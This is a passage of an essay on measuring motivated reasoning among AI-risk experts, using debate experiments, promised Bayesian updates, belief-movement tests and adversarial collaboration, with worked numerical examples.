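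Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then answered questions before and after an hour-long debate. They could win money for accurate answers. They estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would help one side if true. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, so that confidence in their own speaking ability would not affect the answer.

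Before hearing their opponents, debaters on the two sides differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on the other debates. After the debate the gaps were 5 and 8 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been listening. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias on the facts as the others, but just as much in their confidence. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

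All the debaters knew their side before they prepared, so these results show the effect of having a side to defend, but not whether learning it early makes the bias worse. The effects are smaller than most of those found in the laboratory, at about a fifth of the average size. Still, they come from skilled people in a setting they chose, and they suggest that an hour of good argument does little to remove a bias that the arguing itself keeps reinforcing.

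Debate did narrow another disagreement. Debaters whose politics fitted the motion were 4.6 points more inclined than the others to believe facts that supported it before the debates, but only 1.4 points more inclined afterward. Many debaters had argued against their own politics, so the debate had not given them a reason to defend their own political views.

### What a debate may do to AI experts

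AI experts who write books about extinction, testify to legislators or dismiss the danger in interviews resemble the people who had to write an argument more than the voters who only judged one. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing, but they did not test this. If they are right, prominent people on both sides of the AI dispute are at greater risk of motivated reasoning than forecasters who seldom argue in public. But these prominent people may have started arguing because the evidence convinced them.

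A structured debate may also create some of the bias its organizers hope to measure. In the 2023 collaboration, participants took part as members of a skeptical or a concerned camp, and presumably knew which camp they were in when they read the other's material. Participants in the 2022 tournament could win prizes for useful arguments. Under these conditions, people who would otherwise weigh a new paper fairly might instead search it for arguments that support their side.

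For people near 50%, the 11.8-point gap in Little and Nunnari's second experiment corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in odds. During the 2023 collaboration, the ratio between the two camps' median odds fell from 333 to 208, also a factor of 1.6. If the collaboration's format pushed the camps apart as strongly as the experiment did, it could have hidden half of the convergence that would otherwise have occurred. This is probably an overestimate, because the experts already had a side before the project began and were working together on cruxes instead of competing to win. An effect of this size is far too small to explain the initial gap between the camps.

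Organizers could reduce the risk by having experts read and judge new evidence before they know they will discuss it with the other camp. They could also ask everyone to list the weaknesses in their own case before each conversation, as the business students did, or to argue for the opposite view. Little and Nunnari suggest that arguing against one's own opinion might reduce polarization.

### A test on a fresh question

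To find out whether AI experts are susceptible to this bias, researchers could ask them questions on which they have no established position, such as whether a new method of monitoring AI agents caught at least 80% of the sabotage attempts in an unpublished evaluation. The researchers would know the answer and prepare six short pieces of evidence, three supporting each answer. Each expert would give a probability, read the evidence, write a page arguing for "yes" or "no," and give a final probability. A coin toss would decide which side the expert argued, and another would decide whether the expert learned it before or after reading the evidence. Experts could win one prize for a persuasive page and another for an accurate final forecast.

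If having a side affects how experts read the evidence, the difference in final forecasts between those who argued "yes" and those who argued "no" should be larger among experts who learned their side before reading than among those who learned it afterward. Otherwise, the difference should be the same in both groups. Since the organizers know the answers, they could also check which group was more accurate.

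Two changes to Little and Nunnari's procedure would make the result easier to interpret. The late learners could give a forecast after learning their side and take a short break before writing, so that both groups had two separate chances to change their forecasts. Everyone could also keep the evidence in front of them while making the final forecast, so that forgetting alone could not explain any remaining order effect.

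The main practical difficulty is the number of answers needed. If experts' answers varied as much as those of Little and Nunnari's participants, the organizers would need about 2,700 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.7-point effect. The 22 people in the 2023 collaboration would each have to answer more than 120 questions. A group of 169 people, the size of the 2022 tournament, would have to answer 16 each. At half an hour per question, those 16 would take each person eight hours, much less than most participants in the 2023 collaboration put in.

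Even a clear result would not show whether an expert's forecast of catastrophe is biased. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, read nearly everything on the subject after taking a side, and an experimenter cannot have them reread it without one. Also, a motive that only shifted their starting point would not produce an order effect.

How an expert arrived at a forecast would be better evidence than a score on the monitoring question, but people don't remember very reliably why they came to believe something.

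## Whether experts update as they said they would

If an expert writes down in advance how an event would change their mind, anyone can later compare the expert's new belief with what they said it would be, without relying on the expert's memory. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock, later a co-author of the report on the 2023 collaboration, tried this with political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

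### Promises from political experts

Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert in the early 1980s is 70% sure that the Soviet system can't reform itself. The expert gives major reforms a 20% chance if this view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is right. If the reforms come, the expert's odds should go from 7:3 to 7:9, a fall in confidence from 70% to 44%. If they don't come, confidence should rise to 82%.

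Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount their own numbers implied, and hedgehogs by 19%. In the Soviet example, a fox would end at about 55% and a hedgehog at 65%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

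Part of the difference between hedgehogs and foxes may come from a common error in weighing evidence rather than from motives. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Hedgehogs tend to make bolder predictions, so by their own stated probabilities a surprise is stronger evidence against them. If two experts both respond to a surprise as if its likelihood ratio were 2, one who had promised to treat it as 3 has moved 63% of the promised distance in log odds, while one who had promised 30 has moved only 20%. But this error can't explain why some hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

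### Wrong timing, near misses and upset conditions

Experts who had been wrong usually had an explanation. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two classic ones, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Experts can also say that their forecast depended on a condition that didn't hold. For example, someone who predicted that sanctions would topple a government can say that neighboring countries ignored the sanctions.

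Each of these defenses is sometimes correct. Suppose one theory gives a country a 50% chance of a successful coup, a 30% chance of a failed one and a 20% chance of no attempt. A rival theory gives 10%, 10% and 80%. If a coup fails, the first theory's main prediction was wrong, but the failed attempt is three times as likely under that theory as under its rival, so an expert who held the first theory should become more confident in it.

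An honest expert who excuses their own near misses would also excuse their opponents'. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts commonly excused their own, but almost none excused other people's. This is better evidence of bias than the 19% figure, because someone who merely under-reacts to evidence would have no reason to treat the two differently. Still, experts probably know more about how close their own predictions came.

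Researchers can test a near-miss defense by rescoring everyone's forecasts as if the near miss had happened. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists. Their lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but vanished when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out.

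A missed date should also lower an expert's confidence in later dates. Suppose an AI researcher gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to run a company by 2030 and a 90% chance that it will by 2040. If 2030 passes without it, the researcher's probability for 2040 should fall to 75% (the 30% they had assigned to the 2030s, divided by the 40% that remains). Someone who still says 90% has ignored the evidence from the years that passed without it.

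A defense based on an unmet condition is most convincing when the expert named the condition beforehand. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose that reviewers judge defenses made afterward by grading how forcefully each side dismisses unwelcome findings and whether its explanations lead to new discoveries. Experts who break a promise to update without giving a testable reason would fail. If evaluators find dangerous capabilities in a system and a skeptic says the test was too artificial to matter, the skeptic should be willing to predict that the system will not behave that way in ordinary use.

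Without a written forecast, people may not notice that they were wrong. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Afterward, nearly everyone felt vindicated, and conservatives who had said the Soviet Union would never change said they had forced it to change. Many of Tetlock's experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

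### What the expert's own numbers settle

An expert who says in advance how much a finding would change their estimate of the risk supplies the likelihood ratio that is missing from most disputes about AI. Observers then only have to check whether the expert updates by that much. The expert can't cite distrust of the source as a reason not to update, because the promised change should already account for it. Blake, a skeptic in the 2023 collaboration, doubted that a dangerous-capability finding would mean much and promised to go only from 0.20% to 0.22%. If evaluators announce such a finding, Blake can keep that promise by hardly moving, whereas a skeptic who promised to go from 0.1% to 1% would have to raise their estimate tenfold.

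The test still can't detect a motive that only shifted the starting forecast, or one that affected the promise itself. For example, an expert who says that no finding would change their mind has made no promise to update that they could break.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore want each side to make bold bets, but people can make bolder bets than they realize. In one of their examples, skeptics of long-range forecasting predict that expertise will have an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Optimists predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If these predictions are normally distributed and a study finds an effect of 0.4, the result is about 800 times as likely on the optimists' prediction. A skeptic who had been 99% sure would have to drop to 11%. Few would, and the rest could reasonably reply that they never meant to call large surprises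 so improbable. The organizers of the 2023 collaboration largely avoided this problem by asking participants directly what they would believe if an event happened.

Experts may also be careless with their numbers. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts nearly always calculated the chance of an event as if their own view were certainly right. The Soviet expert should have given reforms a 32% chance overall (70% × 20% plus 30% × 60%), but an expert who made this mistake would have said 20%. An organizer can catch such mistakes before the event and ask for a revision.

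### When hypothetical facts turn out to be true

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, ran a similar test on 2,000 Americans. Each person answered questions about five of nine subjects, which included taxes, policing and climate change. On climate, for example, they guessed how many of the last 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record. The researchers then told some people the true figure, 19, and asked how strongly they agreed with statements such as a call for strong government action. They asked others what they would think if the figure were 19, without saying whether it was. A control group gave its opinions without being told any figure.

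People who considered the facts as hypotheticals said their opinions would be noticeably different from the control group's, but people who learned that the same facts were true had almost the same opinions as that group. The gap was statistically significant for five of the nine topics, and most of it came from facts that didn't suit a person's politics.

People in the hypothetical group may have overestimated how much they would update for a reason other than motivated reasoning. They considered three different figures on separate pages, which may have suggested to them that their answers should vary. But *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found that people regard hypothetical evidence as less informative than real evidence, which should make them underestimate how much they would update.

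If people tend to overstate how much they will update, they should do so equally for welcome and unwelcome facts, so the difference between the two is the best evidence of a motive. But Lilley and Wheaton classified a fact as unwelcome if it was further from the typical guess on a person's own side than from the typical guess on the other side. Unwelcome facts were therefore usually more surprising, and people tend to under-react to strong evidence even when they have no stake in it. The researchers could check this by comparing welcome and unwelcome facts that were equally far from a person's guess.

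Stating a hypothetical opinion also changed how people answered later. At the end of the survey, the researchers told the hypothetical group the true facts and asked for their opinions. People mostly answered as they had said they would on the question for which they had stated a hypothetical opinion. On a closely related question, they fell short by almost as much as people who had never stated one. After a week, they also fell short on the first question, though by less.

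Lilley and Wheaton see this as a limited way to reduce bias. It also complicates the test, because people may keep a promise only to look consistent. A concerned expert might lower a forecast of catastrophe as promised after good news about alignment, but keep describing the danger to journalists in the same terms. Organizers could ask a random half of the experts for promises and ask the other half only for their forecasts before and after the event. If the second group's forecasts changed less, that would suggest the promises had influenced the first group.

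### A promise due by 2030

Participants in the 2023 collaboration said how they would update their forecasts, and researchers can check whether they do. Yael, the concerned participant whose forecast was 22.9%, said it would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found dangerous capabilities by 2030. If evaluators announced such a finding in 2029 and Yael then reported 24%, Yael would have moved 0.06 in log odds instead of the promised 0.39, or about 16% of the way.

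This looks like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs, but there could easily be an innocent explanation. The finding might satisfy the wording of the question without being what Yael had in mind. For example, the system might have copied itself only after its testers removed most of the obstacles. Yael may also have received good news in the meantime. News with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 would be enough to lower a forecast from 30.5% to 24%, and several concerned participants lowered their odds by about that much during the collaboration.

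One concerned participant who started at 22.9% had already dropped to 17.5% by the end of the project. If someone who had made Yael's promise dropped to 17.5% before the event, applying the promised likelihood ratio of about 1.5 would bring their forecast to 24%. Reporting 24% would then keep the promise in full, even though the same number seemed to break it. To check a promise, organizers need a new forecast shortly before the event, and they should compare likelihood ratios instead of final percentages.

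They can't wait until the last minute, though, because people often see an event coming. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, which implies a forecast of 19.4% if evaluators never make it. If leaks and earlier tests had raised that chance to 90% by the day before the announcement, Yael's forecast should have been 29.4% by then. The announcement would then add only about one percentage point, and an organizer who measured from the day before might wrongly conclude that Yael had hardly responded. Asking for the chance of the finding along with each new forecast would prevent this mistake.

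Comparing the two camps by how fully they update as promised would be unfair to the skeptics. A typical skeptic promised to treat the finding as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If people under-react to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence, skeptics will tend to update less than they promised, while concerned participants who promised a ratio of 1.5 may update more. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the questions that mattered most to the concerned camp were mostly about alignment, while those that mattered most to the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

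A fairer test would compare how each expert responds to welcome and unwelcome events that they had promised to treat as equally strong evidence. It would need several events of each kind, because one broken promise reveals little. If a skeptic kept most promises to become less worried but few promises to become more worried, neither general under-reaction nor a low prior would explain the difference.

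### Counting every change of mind

Some experts never say in advance how they would update, but do publish repeated forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for a series of forecasts that doesn't require knowing the evidence behind them. It relies on the idea that rational people who change their minds a lot should, on average, become more certain.

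They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If a forecast goes from p to q, the difference between the two is:

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

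An honest forecaster's expected next forecast is the current one, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25% at first, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

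Too much movement suggests that someone overreacts to news or forgets what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact or have confirmation bias strong enough to make them confident without ever wavering. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait.

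The test needs far more movement than AI forecasters have produced. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend total movement of at least 3. The changes between first and last forecasts in the 2023 collaboration add up to about 0.11, and 0.09 of that comes from the participant who went from 60% to 30%. The skeptics contribute almost nothing, because doubling a forecast from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one millionth, and it would take three million such changes to reach 3. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of very small movements can never fail the test, however the forecaster arrived at it.

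Collecting many forecasts of extinction by 2100 would not fully solve this, because they all concern one event and change with the same news. Researchers could instead apply the test to experts' forecasts on many short-term AI questions, but the results would show how experts handle AI news in general, not whether they want a particular answer about catastrophe.

Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a variation of the test, which checks for drift back toward a particular number, might detect motivated beliefs better if researchers know which number a person prefers. An expert who wanted to keep saying "under 1%" might move to 2% after alarming news and then drift back down without a good reason. If this happened repeatedly, it would be a sign of motivated reasoning.

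### The Olympiad medal

The outcomes of some short-range questions in the 2022 tournament have already given participants a reason to reconsider. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the tournament's experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

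The result surprised both groups, but the AI experts had given it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI progress should now give the experts a weight of 79%. If they used the same weights for the groups' extinction forecasts, which were 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, the weighted average would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

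A superforecaster could reject that last step without motivated reasoning. When Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed this kind of tournament in 2022, they warned that the relevance of questions with quick answers to long-run risks is debatable. Accuracy on the early questions turned out to be unrelated to beliefs about those risks. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, so learning that it will come sooner need not change their forecasts of catastrophe much.

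The medal would have been a better test if participants had said in 2022 how it would affect their forecasts of extinction. A skeptic who had called it irrelevant then could reasonably keep the same forecast now. One who first called it irrelevant in August 2025 might be right, but would sound like the experts who told Tetlock that they had only been wrong about the timing. To see whether participants have changed their minds, researchers would need to compare each participant's long-range forecasts from before and after the medal.

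The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did change position publicly. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

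Because Patel gave a reason, readers can judge whether progress in mathematics is good evidence about progress in AI research. They can't tell from the essay alone whether Patel changed the forecast by the right amount, because that would require an earlier statement of how much such progress should shorten it. It is also hard to say which answer Patel might have wanted, since someone who interviews AI researchers for a living could gain an audience from a dramatic forecast or be embarrassed by abandoning a cautious one.

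## What the tests can show when used together

Most results of these tests, including a broken promise to update, fit more than one explanation of why an expert resists an argument. For each explanation, the table lists the result to expect from each test if that explanation alone applies. A dagger (†) marks a result that a directional motive would also produce, so that test can't distinguish the two explanations.

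| Test | Directional motive | Principled resistance | Ignorance of the case | Distrust of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before and after a debate | Little change | Little change † | Little change if the case never gets through † | Little change † |
| Grading the other side's best argument | Low grade | Low grade † | Low grade † | Low grade † |
| Ideological Turing test | Usually passes | Usually passes † | Usually fails | Usually passes † |
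| Grading a method before and after seeing its result | Grade falls too far after an unwelcome result | Grade stays within the limits of Bayes' rule | Same as principled resistance | Same as principled resistance |
| Reports of known reliability | More weight to welcome reports | Equal weight | Equal weight | Equal weight |
| Messages fitted to the expert's own estimate | More trust in welcome messages | Equal trust | Equal trust | Equal trust |
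| Learning which side to argue before or after reading | Side has more influence if learned first | Order makes no difference | Order makes no difference | Order makes no difference |
| Promised updates | Falls short mainly after unwelcome events | Welcome and unwelcome events make no difference | Same as principled resistance | Same as principled resistance, but promises little |

These predictions assume that the motive affects how the expert handles evidence during the test. If the motive had only shifted the expert's starting forecast, as in Little's model, the results would match those for principled resistance in every row.

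The tests are also poor at separating principled resistance from distrust, but researchers could separate the two by changing the name on an argument. If a skeptic grades an essay on AI takeover much lower when it carries a safety organization's name instead of a superforecaster's, distrust probably explains much of the low grade. A skeptic who objects to long chains of reasoning should grade it about the same under either name. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers would need an essay that people from both camps had endorsed.

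Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured motives and prior beliefs separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a made-up study of the policy. Only some of them knew the study's results. Both their beliefs and their preferences contributed to biased judgments.

This design might work well with AI experts whose interests conflict with their beliefs. For example, an engineer with shares in an AI company may think catastrophe is likely, and an employee of a safety organization may think it is unlikely. If such people favor evidence that fits their beliefs over evidence that suits their employers, money probably isn't biasing them, although they might still want to be proved right.

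### One expert's results

Suppose a skeptic passes the ideological Turing test, gives the concerned camp's best argument a low grade, and moves less than promised when evaluators find dangerous capabilities. An observer began by thinking the four explanations equally likely. The percentages in the middle rows are illustrative:

| | Directional motive | Principled resistance | Ignorance | Distrust |
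|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the tests | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of passing the Turing test | 70% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of giving a low grade | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of moving less than promised | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Probability after all three results | 47% | 23% | 7% | 23% |

To get the last row, the observer multiplies the numbers in each column and rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. Passing the Turing test raises the probability of a directional motive from 25% to 30% by making ignorance unlikely, the low grade leaves it unchanged, and the broken promise raises it to 47%. The skeptic is still slightly more likely than not to have no directional motive, though a critic might find the three results damning together.

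The observer would learn more from how the skeptic responds to good news, because a general tendency to under-react should show up there too. Suppose that, among people who fall short after bad news, two-thirds of those with a motive keep their promises after good news, compared with one-third of those without one. The probability of falling short only after bad news is then 40% with a motive and 10% without one, so if the skeptic does this, the observer should raise the estimated probability of a motive to 64%. If the skeptic falls short after both, the probability is 20% either way, and the observer should return to an estimate of 30%.

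### Results that repeat each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the results is correct only if the results are independent under a given explanation. Suppose the researchers also ask the skeptic to grade the evaluators' report, and the skeptic calls it poor. Anyone who sincerely thinks a report is poor will probably change their view less than they promised before reading it. The low grade and the broken promise may reflect a single judgment, so an observer who has counted one should give the other little weight.

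Treating overlapping test results as independent can greatly overstate the probability of a motive. If three results are each twice as likely with a motive as without one, and are independent, they raise that probability from 25% to 73%. If all three come from the same judgment, they count as one result and raise it only to 40%.

Observers can have motives too. Like the participants in Bolte and Fan's experiment, a concerned researcher might count three signs of one skeptic's bias as separate evidence because the researcher likes what they suggest, and a skeptic could do the same when judging a concerned researcher.

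Researchers could estimate the overlap by giving the same people the same tests on a subject they have no stake in, such as crop yields. If those who do badly on one test also do badly on another, carelessness with probabilities may be affecting both.

Overlap between the tests also limits how far good results can clear an expert. Suppose half of all motivated experts have a motive that only shifted their starting forecast. They will do well on every test, however many there are. Even if the tests caught all the other motivated experts and never accused anyone wrongly, a perfect record would lower the probability of a motive only from 25% to 14%.

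### What eleven people can reveal

Each camp in the 2023 collaboration had eleven members, too few for most of these tests. The simplest way to test whether the skeptics trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones is a sign test, which counts how many people lean each way. If nobody is biased, each skeptic is equally likely to lean either way, and the chance that at least nine of the eleven lean the same way is 6.5%. The chance for at least ten is 1.2%. Researchers who accept the usual 5% chance of a false alarm therefore need at least ten to lean the same way.

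They would usually miss even a strong bias. If each skeptic has a 75% chance of leaning toward welcome messages, the chance that ten or eleven do so is:

11 × 0.75¹⁰ × 0.25 + 0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.20

The test would miss this bias four times out of five, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the skeptics were unbiased. Researchers would need about 30 skeptics to detect it 80% of the time. They could combine the two camps and count how many of the 22 people favor their own side, but they would still detect the bias only about half the time, and they could not tell which camp was more biased.

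Comparing the two camps requires even more participants. Suppose nine of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants favored their own side. If the camps were equally biased, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 36% of the time, so it would be only weak evidence that the skeptics were more biased.

A sign test doesn't measure how far each person leans. Researchers can learn more from a small group by asking many questions and averaging the answers, as they would in the version of Thaler's test for AI experts.

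### Claims about a camp and claims about a person

A test can give a clear result for a camp as a whole and still misjudge many of its members. Suppose a test flags 80% of motivated experts and 20% of the others, and a quarter of 22 experts are motivated. On average it will flag 4.4 motivated experts and 3.3 others, so a flagged expert has only a 57% chance of being motivated. A journalist who named every flagged expert would wrongly accuse about three people.

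To make a claim about one named expert, researchers would need far more answers from that person. With Thaler's method, they would need about 150 questions to clearly distinguish a 9-point difference in that person's trust from chance. Experts might also be more willing to take part if the organizers promised to publish only the results for each camp.

Permanently labeling an expert a motivated reasoner may be a mistake. In their experiments on ballot measures, Little and Nunnari found that motivated reasoning varied little with party, strength of party attachment or prior opinion. They tentatively conclude that the situation, especially whether someone has to argue for a position, matters more than personal traits. If that holds for AI experts, someone who would read a paper fairly at home might read it unfairly while preparing for a televised debate.

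### Rules for using the tests fairly

Researchers should choose the tests and the measure of bias before seeing any results. If they run six independent tests on each of two camps, and every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Switching between percentage points and odds can also change which camp looks more biased.

Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your enemies close*, argue that behavioral scientists can protect a favored theory by choosing a convenient definition of what they study. Publishing plans and data doesn't prevent this, because a researcher can publicly commit to a biased measure. Clark and colleagues propose that opponents design tests together, and that journals build these collaborations into peer review.

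Opponents can also agree in advance on what would count as a serious problem. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, researchers disagreed about why students support restrictions on controversial speakers. One side expected the motive to be discrimination against conservative views, and the other expected it to be concern for academic standards and vulnerable groups. They registered their predictions beforehand and worked with an impartial referee. The first side committed to treating 20% support for restrictions as a problem, a figure the team acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary.

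Both camps should take every test, with material that is equally unwelcome to each. Judges of the ideological Turing test should not know who wrote an answer, and those assessing excuses for broken promises should not know which camp an excuse came from. A neutral person can also do the analysis. Bowes and colleagues gave theirs to a moderator who had no part in designing the study and had not led published work supporting any of the rival views.

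The researchers also need to define good reasoning. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, experiments can show whether people follow Bayes' rule but not whether they should. If one camp adopts Kahan's standard for grading evidence and the other adopts the Bayesian one, they could agree on every number and still disagree about who was biased.

Even proof of a motive would not show that an expert's conclusion was false. Suppose each camp's odds were biased toward its own view by a factor of about 1.45, as in Thaler's political experiment. Correcting for this would raise the skeptics' final median forecast in the 2023 collaboration from 0.12% to 0.17% and lower the concerned camp's from 20% to about 15%. The camps' odds would still differ by a factor of about 100.

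Evidence of a motive gives observers a reason to rely less on an expert's word. Suppose someone lowers their forecast from 5% to 2% because a respected skeptic gives 0.1%, and then learns that the skeptic would have given that number regardless of the evidence. They should go back to 5%, but they have no reason to go higher. They can still check the skeptic's arguments, which are as good or bad as before.

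### Adversarial collaboration as a setting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" but had modest hopes for persuasion. "People don't change their minds," he said in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge.

The best evidence on what participants think happened comes from *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey by Isch, Tetlock and Clark to which 29 scholars from 13 projects responded. Roughly 34% reported a change in beliefs, but the question covered changes on either side, so this figure doesn't show how many people changed their own. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved toward them.

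Five scholars thought their opponent had not changed their views enough, given the results. Nobody said the results favored the other side. This looks like motivated reasoning, but there are other explanations. The researchers had contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that was published or nearly finished. Scholars whose theories did badly may not have answered, and those who expected to lose may never have joined. The results were also often mixed. A neutral arbiter who had worked on several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted it.

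Isch and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had not measured beliefs before and after the projects. One participant advised keeping careful notes of predictions and "conditional beliefs," meaning what one would believe if a certain result came in. Such notes would help because researchers need them to check whether people update their beliefs as promised. Another suggestion in the survey is that organizers could recruit less prominent colleagues if a theory's leading proponents refuse to take part. This might help with AI, since well-known figures have more to lose from a bad result.

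Motives can be useful in this setting. Mayo's *severity and adversarial collaborations* quotes an argument by Ceci and colleagues that each side will want to test the other's predictions as severely as possible, which should give people more confidence in the outcome. A skeptic who badly wants the concerned camp to be wrong may find a weakness in its test that a neutral designer would miss. The argument holds only if each side has a say in how the other's views are tested.

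But a test that both sides accept may not be about what they care about most. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, describes this difficulty. An experiment can distinguish between theories only if each theory predicts its result. Some theories can make a prediction only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in it, and the experiment may concern a side issue. For example, the AI camps could easily agree to forecast next year's incident counts, although neither thinks the counts reveal much about extinction.

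The losing side can also revise its theory afterward. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* warns that projects costing millions of dollars and lasting years may therefore fail to eliminate any theory. Revising a theory after a surprising result is normal in science, so the AI camps would need to say beforehand which revisions they would consider reasonable.

Scholars have little incentive to start adversarial collaborations, which take a lot of work and often produce modest findings. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, a post on the blog Unsafe Science, Clark argues that publishers, employers, editors and funders should reward this work when scholars publish conflicting conclusions. For AI risk, a foundation could pay for a joint test before funding another report from either camp alone.

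### Using AI to design the tests

Language models may reduce some of the work of adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them in a dispute about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate this share more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the participants' own community. The models extracted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered studies that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities.

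People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the same group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in how confident they were in the main hypotheses. The models may not have caused this convergence, since Mellers and colleagues did not compare the project with one run without AI, and the camps also had new data that bore directly on their dispute.

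Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be harder in a dispute about AI, because the companies that build the models have a stake in the answer. Organizers could use models from several companies and have each camp correct the summary of its own claims before anyone designs a test.

*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further by having language models represent the rival theories. Each model works with a theory and one or more programs that turn it into predictions. A calculation finds where the predictions differ, and the models propose experiments to test those differences. They register predictions, see the outcome, criticize one another and may revise their assumptions before the next round.

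The two AI camps could borrow the first step and look for short-term questions on which their predictions differ most. The other steps would be harder, because neither camp has a program that turns its worldview into a probability of extinction. The researchers also tested their system on simulated data from a known model, so they could check whether it favored the right theory, but nobody has a known answer to check against for AI catastrophe.
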